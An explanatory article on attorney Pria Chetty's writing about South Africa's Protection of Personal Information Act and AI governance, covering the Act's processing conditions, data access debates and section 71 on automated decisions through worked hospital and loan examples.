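# Pria Chetty on South Africa's data protection law and the governance of AI

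## Pria Chetty's work and the law she writes about

Pria Chetty is a South African attorney who heads Research ICT Africa, a digital policy institute in Cape Town. She has worked on data protection, the law on how organisations may collect, use and share information about people, since before South Africa had a statute on it. The country now has the Protection of Personal Information Act 4 of 2013 (POPIA), which an independent body, the Information Regulator, enforces. POPIA does not mention artificial intelligence, but it covers much of what AI systems do because many of them learn from information about people, infer things about them or make decisions about them. The communications department published a draft national AI policy on 9 April 2026, but the minister withdrew it seventeen days later.

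### From a law firm to a policy institute

Chetty finished her law degree in 2000 and specialised in electronic and intellectual property law. She founded Chetty Law, a technology law firm whose clients included public agencies, non-governmental organisations and listed companies, according to a note under *The protection principles of the PPI bill* (2011), her column for the trade site The Media Online. She later ran the Southern African technology law practice of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, and worked at the consultancy EndCode.

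Chetty also advised governments while in private practice. She was a regional data protection adviser for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and held a similar role for the African Union. In both roles, according to ICEGOV's *Pria Chetty*, a conference biography, she led work on model frameworks and on national policies and laws for African countries. According to the same biography, she headed policy and programmes on education, skills and digital matters for the British foreign ministry, and then led the digital policy and regulation practice at Genesis Analytics, where her work included AI regulation, open data and privacy.

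In January 2025 Research ICT Africa (2025) announced her as executive director designate, with a six-month handover from its founding director, Alison Gillwald. Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025) confirmed that she had taken up the post as planned. Her current profile, Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty*, also gives her the title of doctor. Her University of Cape Town thesis is on reform of the Promotion of Access to Information Act of 2000 (PAIA), which lets people request records from public and private bodies. She asked how PAIA could open government-held data to public-interest uses while keeping the safeguards that protect people's rights. Chetty has spent years on both PAIA, which opens up information, and the data protection law, which restricts its use. The Information Regulator enforces both.

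### What she has written

Her output on these subjects stretches over fifteen years. Most of the pieces are short, and many concern other countries. By date, the relevant ones are:

- March 2011, a column. The Media Online piece is a guide for companies to the Protection of Personal Information Bill, the draft that became POPIA. It is the only one of these texts that takes the South African statute as its subject.
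- July 2013, slides for the ITU. Chetty (2013), in *Training/Data Protection Law*, taught the basic terms and principles in Rwanda. Chetty's *Presentation Data Protection Law/Policy* (2013) set out for Rwanda's technology ministry what such a law is for. Chetty's *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill* (2013) went through the SADC model law, a non-binding data protection text for the Southern African Development Community.
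- Undated slides from the same ITU project, for Namibia: Chetty's *Presentation of the Draft Data Protection Policy for Namibia* and Chetty's *Presentation Data Protection Law/Policy International Perspectives*.
- May 2021, a country study. With Alon Alkalay of EndCode she wrote the Namibia chapter of a survey of eight countries by Finlay, Yilma and colleagues (2021), *Privacy and Personal Data Protection in Africa*. Gabriella Razzano wrote the South Africa chapter, so the judgements on POPIA in that volume are Razzano's.
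- April 2025, a conference reflection. Chetty (2025), in *Global Summit on AI in Africa*, wrote from Kigali about data governance, meaning the rules, institutions and contracts that settle who may use which data and on what terms. She also questioned what data protection authorities, the regulators in this field, are for.
- June 2025, spoken remarks. Chetty sat on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting, and IGF's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africa's Digital Future* (2025) preserves the captions. They spell her name "Priya" and garble many sentences, so they will bear a paraphrase better than a quotation. At the same forum she moderated a workshop on shared public digital systems, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #257 Data for Impact Equitable Sustainable DPI Data Governance*.
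- July 2025, a second conference reflection. Chetty (2025), in *Reflections on AI governance from AI for Good Summit*, made ten recommendations on AI regulation in general.
- October 2025, a joint framework. Research ICT Africa's *Grounding AI governance in justice* (2025) marked the launch of the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, by Chetty and her colleague Araba Sey, which approaches AI governance through equity, human rights and sustainability.
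- February 2026, a joint policy brief. Chetty and Timcke (2026), in *Strengthening Africa–India digital partnerships*, argued among other things that African states need to write the African Union's data policy framework into national law and enforce it.
- July 2026, an essay and a statement. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026) lists her essay "Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI". On 7 July, by the date in Research ICT Africa's *Global AI Governance Dialogue*, the institute posted her statement to the United Nations dialogue of that name. One of its four recommendations, as Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa, the Sahel and onwards* (2026) reports them, was global recognition that the governance of AI is inseparable from the governance of data.

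Nearly all the evidence for Chetty's account of what POPIA requires of organisations comes from a column she wrote more than two and a half years before the President signed the final text. Her views on AI come mainly from the two reflections of 2025 and the statement of 2026, which address Africa or the world. Applying them to POPIA is an inference, probably a fair one given her career, but she does not spell it out in those pieces. The joint works each have a co-author, so single sentences in them cannot safely be attributed to her alone.

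### The Act

Section 14 of South Africa's Constitution gives everyone a right to privacy. Under the preamble to the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA), this right includes protection against the unlawful collection, retention, dissemination and use of personal information. The state may restrict the right where doing so is reasonable and justifiable, according to *Data Protection in South Africa*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. POPIA aims to balance privacy against access to information and the free flow of information within the country and across its borders.

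Five definitions do most of the work:

- *Personal information* is information about an identifiable living person or, where applicable, an identifiable existing company or other legal person. The Act's examples run from race, health and employment history to biometrics, location, online identifiers and personal opinions. Covering companies is unusual; European data protection law protects only human beings.
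- The *data subject* is the person whom the information is about.
- The *responsible party* is whoever decides why and how to process the information. It may be a state body, a business or an individual. European law uses the word "controller".
- An *operator* processes information for a responsible party under a contract or mandate, as a cloud provider or payroll bureau might.
- *Processing* is any operation on personal information, automatic or not: collecting, storing, consulting, using, linking, distributing, destroying.

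POPIA binds responsible parties domiciled in South Africa and foreign ones that use equipment or other means in the country, unless they use those means only to pass information through it. POPIA prevails over any other statute on personal information that materially conflicts with it. But if the other statute sets more extensive conditions, those conditions apply, so a later law could impose further requirements on a hospital or a bank without any change to POPIA.

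At its centre stand eight conditions for lawful processing, which the Bill called principles:

1. Accountability: the responsible party must ensure compliance with all the conditions, both when it settles the purpose and means of processing and during the processing itself.
2. Processing limitation: processing must be lawful and reasonable, must involve no more information than the purpose needs, and must rest on one of six grounds, of which the data subject's consent is only one.
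3. Purpose specification: an organisation must collect information for a specific, lawful purpose and keep it no longer than that purpose requires.
4. Further processing limitation: any later use must be compatible with the purpose of collection.
5. Information quality: the organisation must take reasonable steps to keep the information complete, accurate and up to date.
6. Openness: it must document its processing and tell people when it collects information about them.
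7. Security safeguards: it must protect the information against loss and unauthorised access, and notify those affected by a breach.
8. Data subject participation: people may ask whether an organisation holds information about them, see it, and request its correction or deletion.

Lawyers often treat the third and fourth conditions together as purpose limitation, which limits an organisation's use of personal information for purposes other than the one it was collected for. The Act prohibits processing children's information or "special" personal information unless a listed exception applies or the Information Regulator has authorised it. Special personal information includes information about a person's health, biometrics, race and political persuasion.

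In March 2011 Chetty told readers that the Bill was "due for promulgation" and advised them to get ready, but organisations did not have to comply until 1 July 2021, ten years and three months later. The President signed the Act on 19 November 2013. The definitions and the part that establishes the Information Regulator came into force on 11 April 2014. The conditions and most of the rest followed on 1 July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. Company guides such as NMG Group's therefore give 1 July 2021 as the date the law took effect, though strictly it is the compliance deadline. Some kinds of processing, including certain uses of unique identifiers such as account numbers, need the regulator's prior authorisation, and from 1 February 2022 organisations could not carry out such processing until they had it.

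### Where AI comes in

Suppose a bank uses past customers' repayment records to train a model that scores loan applicants. The Act lists financial history as personal information, and storing and using the records count as processing. Because the bank decides why and how to process them, it is the responsible party, and the eight conditions apply to the model's training, before it scores any new applicant. Removing the names may not help. POPIA exempts de-identified information only if it cannot be re-identified, meaning that no reasonably foreseeable method could link it back to a person. Years of dated transactions will often fail that test.

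The model then computes a score for a new applicant. No one collected the score from her, but it is still personal information, because the definition requires only that information relate to an identifiable living person. One of the Act's examples is the views or opinions of "another individual" about someone, which describes a bank manager's opinion better than a score produced by software. But the list of examples is open-ended, and the definition of a record includes material derived from information held on a computer. Inferences about health or pregnancy fit the definition more clearly, since the list names both.

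If the bank lets the software refuse the loan without human involvement, section 71, POPIA's rule on automated decisions, may apply as well.

This reading is fairly secure for the bank but less so for cases that differ more from it. Truter, in *Global Data Privacy Guide*, reports very few court decisions on POPIA, so several questions about AI remain open. One is whether the finished model, a large file of numbers, itself contains personal information about the customers whose records were used to train it. The answer would determine whether a customer's request for deletion covers the model or only the database. A company that trains a chatbot abroad on text by and about South Africans, with no equipment in South Africa, appears to fall outside the Act's territorial rule. One could argue that the company "makes use of" South African phones and computers once people there run its app, but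 that argument would more naturally cover the data the app collects than the earlier training.

POPIA expressly excludes purely personal or household activity, the work of Cabinet and the judicial functions of the courts. It also excludes processing solely for journalism, literature or art, as far as freedom of expression requires. The exclusion with the largest consequences for AI covers processing by public bodies for national security or the investigation of crime, since it could include police face recognition. That exclusion applies only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards for the information.

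The Act does not cover other harms because they involve no personal information as it defines the term. A model may help a criminal write malicious software, a farming assistant may recommend the wrong dose of pesticide, or a data centre may strain a town's water supply, all without using facts about an identifiable person. The Act also does not cover a fabricated video of a dead politician, at least as regards the politician, because it protects living people. Chetty's agenda now extends well beyond personal information. In July 2025, Chetty proposed measures including mandatory national safety tests for generative models before their public release and watermarks on AI-generated content, neither of which POPIA provides for.

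## The duties on organisations that collect and use data

In her March 2011 column Chetty drew five measures from the eight principles of the Bill that became POPIA. An organisation should:

- use personal information only for the purpose for which it collected it;
- obtain people's opt-in consent to the processing;
- keep the information secure;
- manage its records so that it knows when to dispose of them;
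- do due diligence when it hires others to process the information or sends it abroad.

She also told organisations to put one person in charge, to write an action plan with a timeline, and to be able to show reporting, oversight and sanctions. She recommended the British regulator's guide to data protection for practical detail, because the Bill's requirements largely matched British and Canadian law.

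Most of this advice still holds under South Africa's Act. Chetty asked for due diligence on contractors, while the Act requires a written contract that binds the contractor, or "operator", to maintain security measures. The operator must also report a suspected breach to its client immediately. The head of a private body is its information officer, even if the body appoints nobody to the role.

The rules on disposal are more complicated than the column suggests. An organisation must destroy, delete or de-identify a record once it has no authority to keep it, so that nobody can reconstruct it. But it may keep the record for as long as it reasonably needs it for lawful purposes related to its work, which gives it considerable discretion. An organisation that has used a record to make a decision about a person must also keep it long enough for that person to ask to see it. A lender that used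 software to score applicants and deleted their data the same evening would probably breach that rule.

Chetty presented her list as incomplete, and its main gap for AI is POPIA's information quality condition, which covers accuracy. That condition matters more once a model is trained on an organisation's records, because an error in one patient's or borrower's file can then affect people who have no file there.

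### Consent and the other grounds

Of the five measures, opt-in consent has the least support in the final law. Read literally, Chetty's wording requires consent for all processing. The Act lets an organisation process information without consent to meet the requirements of a contract with the person, comply with a legal obligation, protect the person's legitimate interest, perform a public body's legal duty, or pursue the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party that receives the information. For example, a bank can record a borrower's repayments without her permission.

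The column may emphasise consent partly because of its readers. The Media Online serves the media and marketing trade, and the column focuses on unsolicited electronic messages, for which the Bill was about to replace an opt-out rule with an opt-in rule based on consent or a business relationship. By July 2013, in slides on Rwanda's draft law, Chetty listed explicit consent as the first of several grounds for processing data. The column therefore looks more like a compressed summary than a considered view that consent is the only valid ground.

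The South African law firm Werksmans advises organisations to use a legal ground other than consent where one fits better, partly because relying on consent can make operations fragile. The organisation has to prove that it obtained consent, and people can withdraw it at any time. Processing done before the withdrawal stays lawful, but a company that retrains its AI model every month, for example, would have to drop the person's records from the next round unless it had another ground for using them.

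A company that relies on its legitimate interests instead of asking for consent must stop processing a person's data if she objects on reasonable grounds relating to her own situation. But she can only object if she knows about the processing, and someone whose records helped train a model may never find out.

### Taking the model law to governments

By 2013 Chetty was explaining these duties to states writing their own laws, as the ITU's international expert in a project to harmonise technology policy across sub-Saharan Africa. Chetty described how Zimbabwe could turn the SADC model law into a national bill. A national assessment first identified existing laws related to privacy. A "cross-walk table" then compared their provisions with the model law to determine what the bill had to contain.

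Her slides do not say who drafted the model law. Her ICEGOV biography credits her with leading work on model frameworks but does not name this one. The documents show that she took the text to governments, but not whether she wrote it.

The slides mostly describe draft laws and give few of her own opinions, but they show how the duties she had listed for companies looked as legislation. Zimbabwe's bill required organisations to notify the data protection authority of their processing and demonstrate their compliance. Its definition of a controller left out public bodies unless a law designated one, a large gap in a country where the state holds health and identity records. POPIA covers both public and private bodies. Rwanda's draft required controllers to appoint a data protection officer and provided for class actions. It also gave organisations two years to comply, which the minister could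 extend to three, while South Africa later allowed one year. For Namibia, Chetty prepared questions for stakeholders about how such a law would affect their organisations and about "market and industry practicalities".

In all three countries she said data protection law should ensure that the benefits of information technology do not come with weaker protection of personal data. She returned to that balance in November 2021, four months after South African organisations had to comply with POPIA, in a video interview for a marketing site, Think with Google's *1 Minute With … Pria Chetty* (2021). She said that privacy laws have to keep up with innovation but that this is "almost impossible". In her view, lawmakers can at best follow new uses of information with a balanced law that enables innovation and protects privacy. She also wanted the law written in accessible language, so that people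 understand how their data is used and who it is shared with.

Her remark applies better to rules about particular products than to POPIA's conditions, which name no technology and so covered model training without an amendment. Chetty has since taken an interest in governance that anticipates change. Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty selected for Africa Foresight Network initiative* (2025) announced a planned working paper on applying scenario planning and regulatory sandboxes to data governance. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test something new under supervision and within agreed limits.

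### Legitimate access

The 2011 column was mainly about restraint. In April 2025, after the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Chetty asked on what terms people and organisations should be able to access data. Her goal is "legitimate data access", which respects the limits of what she calls sovereign data rights. A good cause, such as the response to a pandemic, can justify this access. It should also aim to benefit the data subject, economically or socially, or let people share in the opportunities that digital technology, including AI, creates.

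Chetty thinks data governance should make the conditions of access predictable and help organisations follow the law and best practice. It should also build in rules for safe, ethical and inclusive use. Systems need to be interoperable, technically and in other ways, so that different parties can exchange data for a purpose.

She then argued that legitimate access does not guarantee good results. People need agency over their data, partly because their involvement helps keep it current, accurate and trustworthy. She called for a "public-private-people partnership" in which citizens take part in governance and gain increasing control over how others use their data. This goes further than the right to inspect and correct a file.

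Chetty criticised data regulators as remote from what happens in practice and proposed three changes. The first is to treat accountability, transparency and participation as related, rather than as the separate principles they are in data protection law. In her view, access to data should depend on transparency about its use, exchange and reuse, because people cannot take part meaningfully in something they cannot see. She suggested "techno-legal" tools that combine transparency, participation and reports on accountability.

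Chetty's second proposal is to make data discovery a value in data governance. She did not define the phrase, but she seems to mean that people who could put data to good use should be able to learn that it exists, and that governance should adjust as the data and its uses change. Her example is healthcare, where diagnostic data and evidence of workable solutions improve what AI can offer.

Third, Chetty wants to redesign the licences and contracts that govern data exchange. She thinks the existing ones need "a makeover, to say the least", and she saw room for new African templates designed for current and future uses. She complained that some of the summit's conversations felt abstract and far from actionable outcomes, but parts of her own list have the same weakness.

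### An illustration: a hospital's chest X-rays

Suppose a software company asks a private hospital in Durban for ten years of chest X-rays, with the radiologists' reports, to train a model that detects tuberculosis. The analysis below applies South Africa's data protection Act to this request. Chetty has not published a similar analysis.

The hospital would first ask whether it could de-identify the records, which would take them outside the Act. This may be feasible for the images, but the reports are harder to de-identify because free text can mention dates, occupations and unusual illnesses that someone could match against other sources. This example assumes that some risk of identification remains.

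Health information is special personal information, so the hospital needs an exception to the prohibition on processing it. One exception is patients' consent. Another covers research, if the research serves a public interest and needs the information, or if asking for consent appears impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In both cases the hospital must provide sufficient guarantees against a disproportionate effect on patients' privacy. After ten years, with many patients at new addresses, the hospital could plausibly argue that asking for consent would take disproportionate effort. It could also ask the Information Regulator to authorise the sharing in the public interest. Children's records would need a separate exception.

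An exception lifts only the prohibition, and the ordinary conditions still apply. The hospital needs a ground for the processing, perhaps its own or the company's legitimate interests. It may hand over only what the purpose requires, which rules out billing details and probably most of each patient's file. It must take reasonable steps to make sure the diagnoses are right. If the company trains the model on the hospital's behalf, it is an operator and needs the written security contract. If the company decides for itself what to build, it is also a responsible party, and all the conditions apply to it directly.

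Purpose is the difficult condition. The hospital collected the X-rays to treat the patients. To judge whether training a model is compatible with that purpose, it must weigh how closely the two purposes are related, the nature of the information, the consequences for the patients, how it collected the information, and any contractual rights and obligations. The sensitivity of the records and the company's commercial aim count against sharing, but the consequences for any one patient may be slight, which counts in favour.

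The hospital can avoid this weighing if the further use is for research. The Act treats such use as compatible if the hospital ensures that it serves solely historical, statistical or research purposes and that nobody publishes the information in identifiable form. But the Act does not define "research". A university study of missed diagnoses would surely qualify, but building a product for sale is much less certain to, especially given the word "solely".

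If the research argument succeeds, the Act lets the hospital process health information without consent, reuse it for a new purpose and keep it longer, subject to the safeguards attached to each exception. The hospital also does not have to notify the patients. Patients still have the right to ask which third parties have had access to their information, but those who have not heard about the project have no reason to ask.

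Chetty's idea of linked principles would help with exactly this problem. Applied to the hospital, her proposals might add the following:

- *A test of benefit.* The company would have to show what value patients gain, for instance by making the finished model available to the hospital at low cost.
- *Transparency as a condition of access.* The hospital would publish who has the records, for what use and with what results, even where the research exception spares it from notifying each patient.
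- *Agency.* Patients could help to govern the project. A man whose doctors later found that he had never had tuberculosis could also get his record corrected before the company trained on the wrong label.
- *Discovery.* The hospital might publish a catalogue of its image collections, without the images, so that a public clinic or university could propose a use as easily as a company that already has contacts there.
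- *A better contract.* The agreement could restrict resale and reuse, require reports, and fix what the hospital and its patients receive in return.

The contract would have some legal weight even under the present Act, because contractual rights and obligations are among the factors in the compatibility test. Strict limits on reuse would therefore strengthen the hospital's case for sharing. A hospital could already adopt some of these additions as its own terms, without a new statute.

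Technical design could also reduce how much data the hospital has to hand over. At a workshop Chetty moderated at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, Andrew Vennekotter of Amazon Web Services suggested data clean rooms for medical data, according to the forum's captions. Clean rooms let organisations analyse data together without sharing the raw records.

### Purpose limitation against wider access

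Patients can be frank with a doctor because they expect the information to stay within their care, and purpose limitation protects that expectation. A policy of wider access is based on the value that others could create with the same records. The two conflict most strongly in AI, where the valuable use is often one that nobody had in mind when the information was collected, and one set of records may be useful for many different models.

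In 2025 Chetty did not discuss purpose limitation by name or say that it should give way. It had headed her list in 2011, but it is not among the three principles she wanted to link. Her text can be read cautiously, to mean that organisations would share more data but only within existing law. Her references to the limits of data rights and to conformance with legal standards support that reading. A bolder reading would make a good cause or a benefit to the data subject a reason for access in itself. POPIA already has a narrow version of this for emergencies, since it treats further use as compatible with the original purpose when it is necessary to prevent or mitigate a serious and imminent threat to public health. That would often cover data use in a pandemic, but not a company's ordinary product development.

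Transparency alone does not resolve the conflict. If a hospital shares patients' information for a project that is incompatible with the purpose for which they gave it, the sharing is unlawful even if the hospital tells them everything about the project and they can object.

The conflict is arguably smaller than it looks. At the workshop Chetty moderated, Mariana Rielli of Data Privacy Brazil said that data protection, unlike privacy, assumes personal information will circulate and sets the rules for a just flow. POPIA fits that description fairly well, as the free flow of information is one of the interests it protects. Payal Malik, an economist who had worked at India's competition commission, argued that rules built on individual consent and privacy are important but do not stop a few companies from gathering data through public digital systems and using it to dominate neighbouring markets.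 According to the forum's captions, she wanted contracts that limit what private companies may collect through those systems and oblige them to uphold the public interest. Her proposal is close to Chetty's call for better contracts but gives more detail about who would sign them.

In April 2025, Chetty did not say who decides whether a cause is good enough, or whether access must meet all her criteria or only some. She also left open whether "sovereign data rights" belong to a state, a community or an individual. In the hospital case, a health ministry could favour the project while patients opposed it. Nor did she say whether agency includes a veto, or what happens when a model benefits future patients but not those whose X-rays trained it.

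In her July 2026 Research ICT Africa essay, *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, Chetty proposed communal data trusts, which would treat data as a collective resource. She argued that language communities should own and look after their own datasets and share in the benefits. She also attacked "openwashing", by which she means large technology firms using open-source licences to extract unpaid local labour. A licence that simply lets everyone reuse data would therefore not meet her standard.

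Collective ownership suits recorded speech better than it suits the X-rays, because speakers of a language may already have institutions that can act for them, while a hospital's former patients have little in common beyond having been treated there. POPIA also gives its rights to each data subject separately. A trust could negotiate for the patients, but it is unclear whether its agreement would count as the consent of a patient who had never joined. Chetty also does not explain how the trust should deal with a member who objects.

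### Rules first or benefits first

At a panel in June 2025, Bitange Ndemo, Kenya's ambassador to the European Union, questioned the order in which African states had approached data governance. Kenya had invested in cables and digital training, and he regretted that it had not immediately taught people what data could do about poverty. IGF's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africa's Digital Future A Forum on Data Governance* (2025) records his example of going to villages to show farmers how much fertiliser they need. He did not oppose all regulation, and said that clear rules could enable innovation.

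According to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025), he said in his closing remarks that he wanted to abandon the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, because nobody was implementing it. He thought governments should show what data can do before they regulate.

Wakabi Wairagala of CIPESA, a digital rights organisation, took nearly the opposite view of cause and effect. He argued that people lose interest in public services and public life if the state does not protect their data. His argument implies that trust has to come before the benefits, because people who fear misuse will not take part. He wanted independent bodies that could issue guidance and penalties, and specific protection for minorities and marginalised groups.

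Chetty, whom Digital Watch lists as "Participant 1", agreed with both on some points. Asked where governments struggle, she named fragmented laws, weak enforcement, poor coordination between departments, and shortages of money and political will. She thought it somewhat unfair to expect policy to match the pace of innovation, much as she had in 2021. She complained mainly that users of digital systems get too little attention. She said policymakers should start from these users' demands and inequalities, and use laws and institutions to build their capacity to take part and draw value from data. Her institute was also exploring access to information laws as a way to open up data, through records that public bodies must disclose or can publish without a request. At the end, straight after Ndemo, she said support for national data governance frameworks had to continue.

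Ndemo's farming example does not make a strong case against data protection law. Rainfall, soil and fertiliser figures mostly concern land and weather, and a law like POPIA would hardly affect a service that used them without linking them to particular farmers. His argument is stronger for medical and financial data, where the useful information is personal, but the harm from having no rules is also greater there. South Africa has also had some experience of the order he prefers, in which data use comes before regulation. In 2011 Chetty described the country as a "data protection law haven", where organisations had used personal information for years without a dedicated statute or regulator. That gave companies time to learn how they could benefit from data, but it did not necessarily show villagers the benefits.

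The remaining speakers focused more on practical power. Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's communications minister, said that some officials refuse to share data because they fear transparency, and that her government responds with both education and enforcement. Chetty's hopes for data discovery would meet the same resistance in any public body that prefers not to share its records. Kojo Boakye, who runs Meta's public policy in Africa, asked for more consistent laws across the continent and warned against European-style over-regulation. Bah replied that small countries sometimes choose harsh rules because they see no other way to get large technology companies to negotiate.

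In an essay that Research ICT Africa published in July 2026, Chetty called on African states to use the Malabo Convention to set a continental baseline for privacy. A year earlier, Ndemo had wanted to abandon the treaty.

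## The rule on automated decisions

Section 71 is the only provision of POPIA written specifically for decisions that software makes. It is short, and it depends on several terms that the Act does not define. Under South Africa's statute, a person "may not be subject to" a decision if four things are true:

- The decision has legal consequences for her or affects her to a substantial degree.
- It rests solely on automated processing.
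- The processing uses personal information.
- The processing is intended to provide a profile of her, for instance of her performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences or conduct.

Legal consequences are fairly easy to recognise. For example, a system that stops someone's social grant has changed her legal position. It is harder to tell when a decision affects someone "to a substantial degree". Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, found no South African judgment on the phrase and asked whether the test is the person's own view of the effect or an external standard. An external standard seems more workable, because an organisation must know in advance whether the rule covers its system. Novazi would borrow from European guidance, which counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application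 as a significant effect. Shopping recommendations would usually fall below the threshold.

The profiling requirement makes section 71 narrower than its European counterpart, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers solely automated decisions whether or not they involve a profile. Suppose a university's system rejects every application that arrives after the deadline. The rejection may delay an applicant's studies by a year, but section 71 probably does not apply because the system has assessed nothing about her. Section 71 would apply if the system rejected her because it predicted poor marks.

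Section 71 is wider in another respect, because POPIA also protects companies. For example, a small building firm can rely on the section when software turns down its loan application.

### Exceptions and safeguards

The first exception covers decisions connected with entering into or carrying out a contract. The organisation must either have met the person's request or have taken "appropriate measures" to protect her legitimate interests. These measures must let her make representations about the decision and give her enough information about the "underlying logic" of the processing to do so.

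The second exception covers decisions governed by a law or a code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures. A code of conduct is a set of rules for a sector or activity, which the Information Regulator issues and which binds everyone it covers. The Act does not say what the measures in a code must be. Leipsig, in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making*, a 2024 article in a student law review, points out that the cross-references are circular, because section 71 leads to the provision on codes, which requires appropriate measures for automated decisions and refers back to section 71. A code could therefore offer people less or more protection than the contract exception does.

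Section 71 has no exception for consent, although Novazi lists one. A South African lender therefore cannot avoid the section by adding a consent tick box to its application form. The GDPR does allow solely automated decisions with a person's explicit consent.

### An illustration: a refused loan

Suppose a hairdresser in Polokwane applies through a bank's app for R40,000 to buy equipment. The bank's system reads her statements and her credit bureau record, calculates a score and refuses the loan within a minute. No employee sees the application. A court could disagree with the analysis of this case at several points.

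1. *Does section 71 apply?* Very likely. The system assessed her creditworthiness without human involvement, and the refusal affects her livelihood. A refusal of R50 of airtime on credit might not be substantial enough.

2. *Does an exception apply?* The bank would rely on the contract exception. She could object that the bank never concluded a contract, but "in connection with" is probably broad enough to include a refusal. Since the bank has not met her request, it needs appropriate measures. If it had approved the full loan, she would have no claim to an explanation. An offer of R15,000 at a higher interest rate is a harder case, because the Act does not say whether a partial approval meets the request. A banking code of conduct could also change the answer by supplying measures of its own. Davis and Trott (2024), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*,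 reported that the banking and credit bureau associations had compiled codes but that neither was yet published.

3. *Does she know that software made the decision?* The app says only that her application was unsuccessful. Leipsig finds no duty to tell her more, either in section 71 or in the general duty to notify people, which concerns the collection of their information. Davis and Trott agree, and conclude that the gap makes the right ineffective. Novazi reads the same provisions together as requiring notice. The best argument for Novazi's result is that the bank must give her an opportunity to respond, and she can hardly use one that she has not heard about. But that argument depends on the contract exception and would not help someone whose case falls under a code without a similar safeguard.

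4. *What must the bank explain?* Enough for her to make representations. BusinessLive's *Data subjects, aka humans, deserve over-sight by humans* (2019) expected information about the underlying logic to indicate the purpose of the profiling, but she already knows the purpose. A statement that the bank considers income, debts and payment history would not help her much either. She needs to learn that her bureau record shows an unpaid furniture account and that this counted heavily against her.

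5. *What happens to her reply?* She writes that the account belongs to another woman with the same name. Section 71 does not expressly require a human to read her reply or the bank to decide again. She can separately ask for the correction of the record, and a new application might then succeed. The section gives her no right to the loan itself.

6. *What if the bank ignores her?* She can complain to the Information Regulator or bring a civil claim. The Act treats a breach of section 71 as interference with the protection of her personal information.

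If a clerk approves every output before the bank sends its answer, then on a literal reading the decision no longer rests solely on automated processing, and section 71 does not apply. The two safeguards disappear as well, because they exist only as conditions of the contract exception. The hairdresser receives the same refusal, based on the same mistaken record, but section 71 gives her no right to an explanation or a chance to respond. She keeps her general rights to see and correct her information.

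Davis and Trott say it is unclear whether human confirmation is enough to take a decision outside the section. Novazi argues that a rubber stamp should not be enough, and draws on European guidance under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. On that approach, the decision is still automated in substance if the clerk handles 400 applications a day, sees only the scores and has never changed an outcome. It is a human decision if she reads the statements, phones applicants and regularly reverses refusals. Even then, Novazi notes, reviewers may lack the time, expertise or incentive to challenge the system's recommendations.

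The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the problem differently in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A South African court could reason similarly, but European judgments do not bind it, and the word "solely" gives the bank a serious argument against this reading. Novazi therefore wants Parliament to amend section 71 to define meaningful human oversight, which is safer than waiting for the right case.

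### Chetty and the Namibian bill

Chetty does not appear to have published anything devoted to section 71. The closest text is the chapter on Namibia that she and Alon Alkalay wrote for the 2021 survey by Finlay and colleagues. Namibia's draft bill of September 2020 gave each person a right not to be significantly affected by a solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". Chetty and Alkalay called the right "a strong feature" of the bill. They noted that it had exceptions, but that in certain cases a person could obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision.

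The Namibian bill's wording would have helped the hairdresser at the fifth step because it refers to considering her views, while POPIA requires only an opportunity to express them. That opportunity arguably implies that somebody will consider her views, but the Namibian bill makes this explicit.

Chetty and Alkalay discussed this right under participation, one of five human rights principles they used to assess the bill. The principle entitles people to take an active part in decisions that affect their rights. This is a broader justification than privacy, and it fits Chetty's later call for people to have agency over their data. It also suggests that a fair procedure matters even if the bank's information is accurate and secure. The chapter has two authors and concerns another country's bill, so it is only indirect evidence of what Chetty thinks of section 71.

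The two also compared the bill with international instruments and found that it went further than Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, by expressly including profiling. They listed protection from automated decisions as a right that the bill had and the Malabo Convention lacked, though their own summary of the convention includes a similar right. They left out the SADC model law because, they said, the 2013 text lacked principles, rights and obligations found in the newer bill.

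In a later chapter that he wrote alone, *Regulation of automated decision making and profiling* (2024), Alkalay argues that both the GDPR and POPIA recognise the problem but do not adequately address it. He uses the term "prejudicial computations" for the statistical outcomes and inferences that go into a profile as well as for automated decisions themselves. A law that regulated prejudicial computations could cover the hairdresser's score even if a clerk approved the refusal. The joint chapter does not show that Chetty shares these views.

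### A ban or a right to object

Novazi asks whether section 71 bans certain automated decisions unless an exception applies, or only lets people object to them. A ban would require the bank to have its safeguards in place before it uses the system. If people can only object, the bank can refuse thousands of applicants without safeguards until one complains, and most will not know they can complain.

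Novazi thinks the wording could mean either a ban or a right to object, but quotes it as "shall have the right not to be subject to" such decisions. The Act actually says "may not be subject to", which points more clearly to a ban. It uses the word "object" when it creates a right to object, as it does for direct marketing. Supporters of the right-to-object reading can point out that the Act lists section 71 among data subjects' rights and that the section's chapter has "rights" in its title, but a right not to be subject to something is compatible with a ban on it. Novazi also prefers a ban because it protects people who take no action, though in the article's conclusion Novazi suggests combining it with a right to contest decisions.

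### What an explanation can achieve

Novazi mainly objects that POPIA contains no explicit right to an explanation. Novazi distinguishes a general explanation of how a system works, given before or after a decision, from an explanation of why it reached a particular result. The hairdresser would learn about the furniture account only from the second kind. Novazi relies partly on the EU court's *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data. Disclosing a formula or computer code would not be enough.

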